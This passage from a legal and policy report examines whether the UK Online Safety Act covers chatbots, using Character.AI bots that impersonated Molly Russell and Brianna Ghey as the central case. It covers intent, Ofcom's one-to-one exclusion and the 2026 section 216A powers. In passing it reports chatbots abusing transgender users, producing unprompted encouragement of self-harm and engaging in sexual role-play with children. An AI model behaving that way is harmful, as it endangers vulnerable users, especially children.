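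A third bot, speaking as Brianna Ghey, abuses transgender users. The Act lists abuse that targets people for gender reassignment as harmful to children, in a less serious category than self-harm material. The bot's abuse is less likely to be illegal. The priority offences of stirring up hatred concern race, religion and sexual orientation, according to Taylor Wessing's *Online Safety Act illegal and harmful content*. Scotland has a similar offence protecting transgender people, but under section 59 an unlisted offence counts only if it has an individual victim and, broadly, was created by Westminster. Threatening or repeatedly harassing a particular user could still be illegal.

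Character.AI could meet its duties to children over the second and third bots by preventing children from using them. Adults could keep using both unless the content was also illegal, and the families would have to accept that.

### Whose intent counts

Many offences require a guilty state of mind, which a court would not attribute to a language model. Under section 59(12), the Act's wording does not prevent content generated by a bot "from being capable of amounting to an offence". Winston Taylor points out that this deals with the conduct but leaves open whose intent would count.

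Section 192 of the Act partly addresses how a company should judge whether a bot's content is illegal. To treat any content as illegal, the company needs reasonable grounds to infer that every element of the offence is present, including the mental element, and no reasonable grounds to infer that a defence may succeed. If a bot generated the content, the company considers the state of mind of whoever may be assumed to control the bot.

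This works well for a program that posts messages its owner wrote. With a user-made bot, the creator, the company and the person chatting all have some control. If the creator's instructions tell the bot to encourage self-harm, the intent is easy to infer. If they describe only a 14-year-old who likes music, and the model produces encouragement that the instructions didn't ask for, the creator did not intend it. The company runs the model but probably neither knew of the reply nor wanted it. The person chatting may have provoked the reply, but the offence is encouraging someone else to self-harm.

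A harmful reply that nobody planned is therefore unlikely to be illegal content. Winston Taylor similarly finds the case for attributing intent more convincing when a chatbot follows fixed rules than when AI makes its answers unpredictable.

Jonathan Hall KC, the government's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, had raised the problem before the Molly and Brianna bots were discovered. After talking to extremist personas on Character.AI, he argued in The Telegraph in January 2024 that only humans can commit terrorism offences and that it was hard to identify anyone legally responsible for what such bots produced. He considered the Online Safety Act unsuited to generative AI. When Ofcom published its letter that November, the Molly Rose Foundation welcomed it but asked for clarity on whether a chatbot's output could be illegal content.

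### Criticism of Ofcom

By 29 April 2025, Andy Burrows of the foundation had called Ofcom's response to chatbots "muddled and confused", The Independent reported. The Wall Street Journal had just found that Meta's chatbots would take part in sexual role-play with users, including children. Burrows argued that if the Act had loopholes, Ofcom should "stop dodging the question" and explain how to close them.

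Ofcom's Mark Bunting told MPs the same day that AI content which meets the definition of illegal content, or of content harmful to children, is treated "exactly the same way as any other type of content". This is correct, but Burrows was asking whether a chatbot's reply could meet the definition of illegal content at all. Bunting conceded that the legal position on some of the technology was "not entirely clear". Ofcom could hardly be certain about an untested statute, but it could have said which interpretation it intended to enforce.

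The Molly Rose Foundation later asked Ofcom to investigate whether Meta had breached its duty to assess risks to children, since the company had changed its chatbots only after bad publicity. The argument suits chatbots because a company must consider foreseeable risks before anyone can point to an illegal message. But the Act limits those risks to ones from illegal content and content harmful to children, so a bot that merely claimed to be Molly would probably still fall outside it.

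Several people who shaped the Act think Ofcom reads it too narrowly. Sir Jeremy Wright, a former culture secretary, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 3 November 2026 that the Act "allows for more action than the regulator is prepared to take" (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). Damian Collins, who chaired Parliament's scrutiny of the draft bill, objected to Ofcom's view that platforms do not have to search proactively for illegal content, citing the Act's duty to prevent access to it.

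If Collins is right, a platform cannot just wait for complaints about illegal bots, as Character.AI often seemed to do with impersonations. But even a bolder regulator would have had trouble acting against a bot that broke no law.

### Other legal routes

One part of the Act covers content that is neither illegal nor harmful to children. The largest services, known as Category 1, must enforce their own terms, including any promise to remove a particular kind of user-generated content. Character.AI's terms banned impersonation, so this duty would have been well suited to the Molly and Brianna bots.

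Character.AI was almost certainly too small to fall into Category 1 of the Online Safety Act. It had 3.5 million visitors a day worldwide in January 2024. Regulations made in 2025 set the lower of the category's two thresholds at more than seven million monthly UK users, about a tenth of the population, for services that recommend content and let users share it.

Other laws would have given the families little help. Nobody can sue in the UK for defamation of a dead person, and relatives can sue only over statements that damage their own reputations. UK data protection law covers only information about living people, so Molly's and Brianna's parents could not use it to have their daughters' details deleted. Esther Ghey could have used data protection law against the bot that imitated her, and could have sued for defamation if that bot had seriously harmed her reputation.

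Copyright might have been more useful, because it continues after the death of the person in the picture. A parent who took the photograph on a bot's profile would normally own the copyright and could demand the photograph's removal, but the bot could still use the girl's name.

### The one-to-one exclusion

Ofcom stated the limits of the Act most clearly in its explainer of 18 December 2025. A chatbot falls outside the Act if it meets all three of these conditions:

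- people can interact only with the chatbot and not with other users
- it does not search multiple websites or databases when it responds
- it cannot generate pornographic content

The exclusion follows from the user-to-user test and applies even to a chatbot that imitates the dead, a use the explainer mentions. Ofcom wrote that changing its powers was a matter for government and Parliament.

The search condition brings many of the best-known chatbots under the Act. Rei-Anderson notes that ChatGPT and Claude have long been able to search the web, although it is doubtful how much of their output the search duties cover. Companion apps have less need to search, so the exclusion is most likely to benefit products designed for emotional attachment.

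According to Parallel Parliament's *Internet* (2025), Baroness Lloyd had described the law in much the same way for the government in November 2025, when asked about chatbot conversations that involve no search.

### What Parliament changed in 2026

The scandal over sexual deepfakes made with Grok in January 2026 pushed the government to act. On 16 February the Prime Minister announced new legal powers that would let ministers respond to a consultation on children's lives online without waiting for another Act, according to the UK government's *Growing up in the online world* (2026). Rei-Anderson cites a Financial Times report that the government wanted to bring chatbots such as Grok, Gemini and ChatGPT clearly within the Online Safety Act.

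The government put the chatbot power into a bill already before Parliament. The bill became the Crime and Policing Act on 29 April 2026, according to Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* (2026). Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* took effect that day and added section 216A to the Online Safety Act.

Section 216A allows the Secretary of State to amend almost any part of the Online Safety Act by regulations, to reduce the risk of harm from illegal AI-generated content or from the use of AI services to commit or facilitate priority offences. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations. The section itself imposes no duties on chatbot companies. An "AI service" is any internet service that can generate AI content, even if little of its content comes from AI, so the definition includes one-to-one chatbots.

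The regulations could settle several of the disputes over Ofcom's letter. They could give AI companies the same illegal-content duties as social networks and let Ofcom fine them. For AI-generated content, section 216A drops the requirement that illegal content be user-generated, so it would no longer matter whether the bot's creator, the company or the person chatting generated a reply. Ministers may also rewrite section 59(12) to specify whose intent counts.

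But the power is limited to illegal content and priority offences. Ministers cannot use it to make one-to-one chatbots protect children from lawful material, such as most abuse of transgender people, or to change the Act's definition of harm. A bot that merely claims to be Molly would remain lawful on any service. The law firm CMS described the proposed power as closing the loophole for private chatbots, but this is accurate only for illegal content.

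The same Act makes an organisation guilty of an offence that one of its senior managers commits while acting within their authority. This does little to solve the problem of intent, because a manager would first have to commit the offence, and few would intend a chatbot to encourage self-harm.

A second law from April 2026, the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act, could fill part of the gap because it gives ministers broad powers to restrict children's access to online services. In its later response to the consultation, the UK government (2026) confirmed that it would ban social media companies from serving under-16s. If ministers also restricted children's access to companion chatbots, children would be better protected from lawful but harmful replies, but this would not stop adults from making bots of the dead.

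Rei-Anderson doubts that extending the Online Safety Act is the right approach. The Act's duties aim to limit the spread of content between people, whereas a chatbot can harm the one person it talks to. Enforcing those duties might require companies to monitor private conversations. It could also burden sites that host downloadable models, since each model might need its own risk assessment. Section 216A lets ministers exempt some kinds of AI service, which could reduce that burden, but the privacy problem is harder to avoid if companies have to detect illegal replies in private chats.

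### Where things stood in December 2026

Ministers do not appear to have laid draft regulations under section 216A before Parliament by 5 December 2026. Unless they do so before 31 December, the Secretary of State must report to Parliament by that date on progress towards making them. The Act sets no deadline for the regulations themselves, and the one-to-one exclusion stands until they take effect. In June, a junior minister, Kanishka Narayan, was still telling MPs that the Act protects users of "some AI chatbots", according to Parallel Parliament's *Internet* (2026).

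Ofcom does not appear to have announced any investigation of Character.AI, which is now bankrupt and selling its platform. Ofcom's case against Novi, another provider of AI companions, concerns whether the company's age checks keep children away from pornography. Novi had between 100,000 and 300,000 monthly UK users in late 2025, according to SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service*. Ofcom can pursue that case without deciding who generates a bot's replies, so the case may do little to test the reasoning in the 2024 letter.

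Ofcom has been studying companion chatbots more broadly. On 24 November 2026 it published a survey of children's chatbot use, announced in *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026). The survey covered 2,004 children aged 8 to 17 and their parents in August and September, according to Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026). Of the children who used the internet, 81% had used a chatbot in the previous six months. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* gives the same figure for ages 11 to 17 only, and 64% for adults.

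Among the children who used chatbots, 53% used them for schoolwork and 9% for company or to have someone to talk to. The 9% may not include children who ask a chatbot for personal advice but do not think of it as company. The survey did not measure whether chatbots harmed anyone.

Ofcom's discussion paper *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), released the same day, looks at what AI companions could mean for online safety. According to Children of the Digital Age, it considers risks beyond individual harmful messages. A child might come to rely on a chatbot over months of conversation in which no single reply is illegal or even on the Act's list of harmful content. Regulations under section 216A could not deal with that kind of dependence, because the power covers only illegal content and priority offences.
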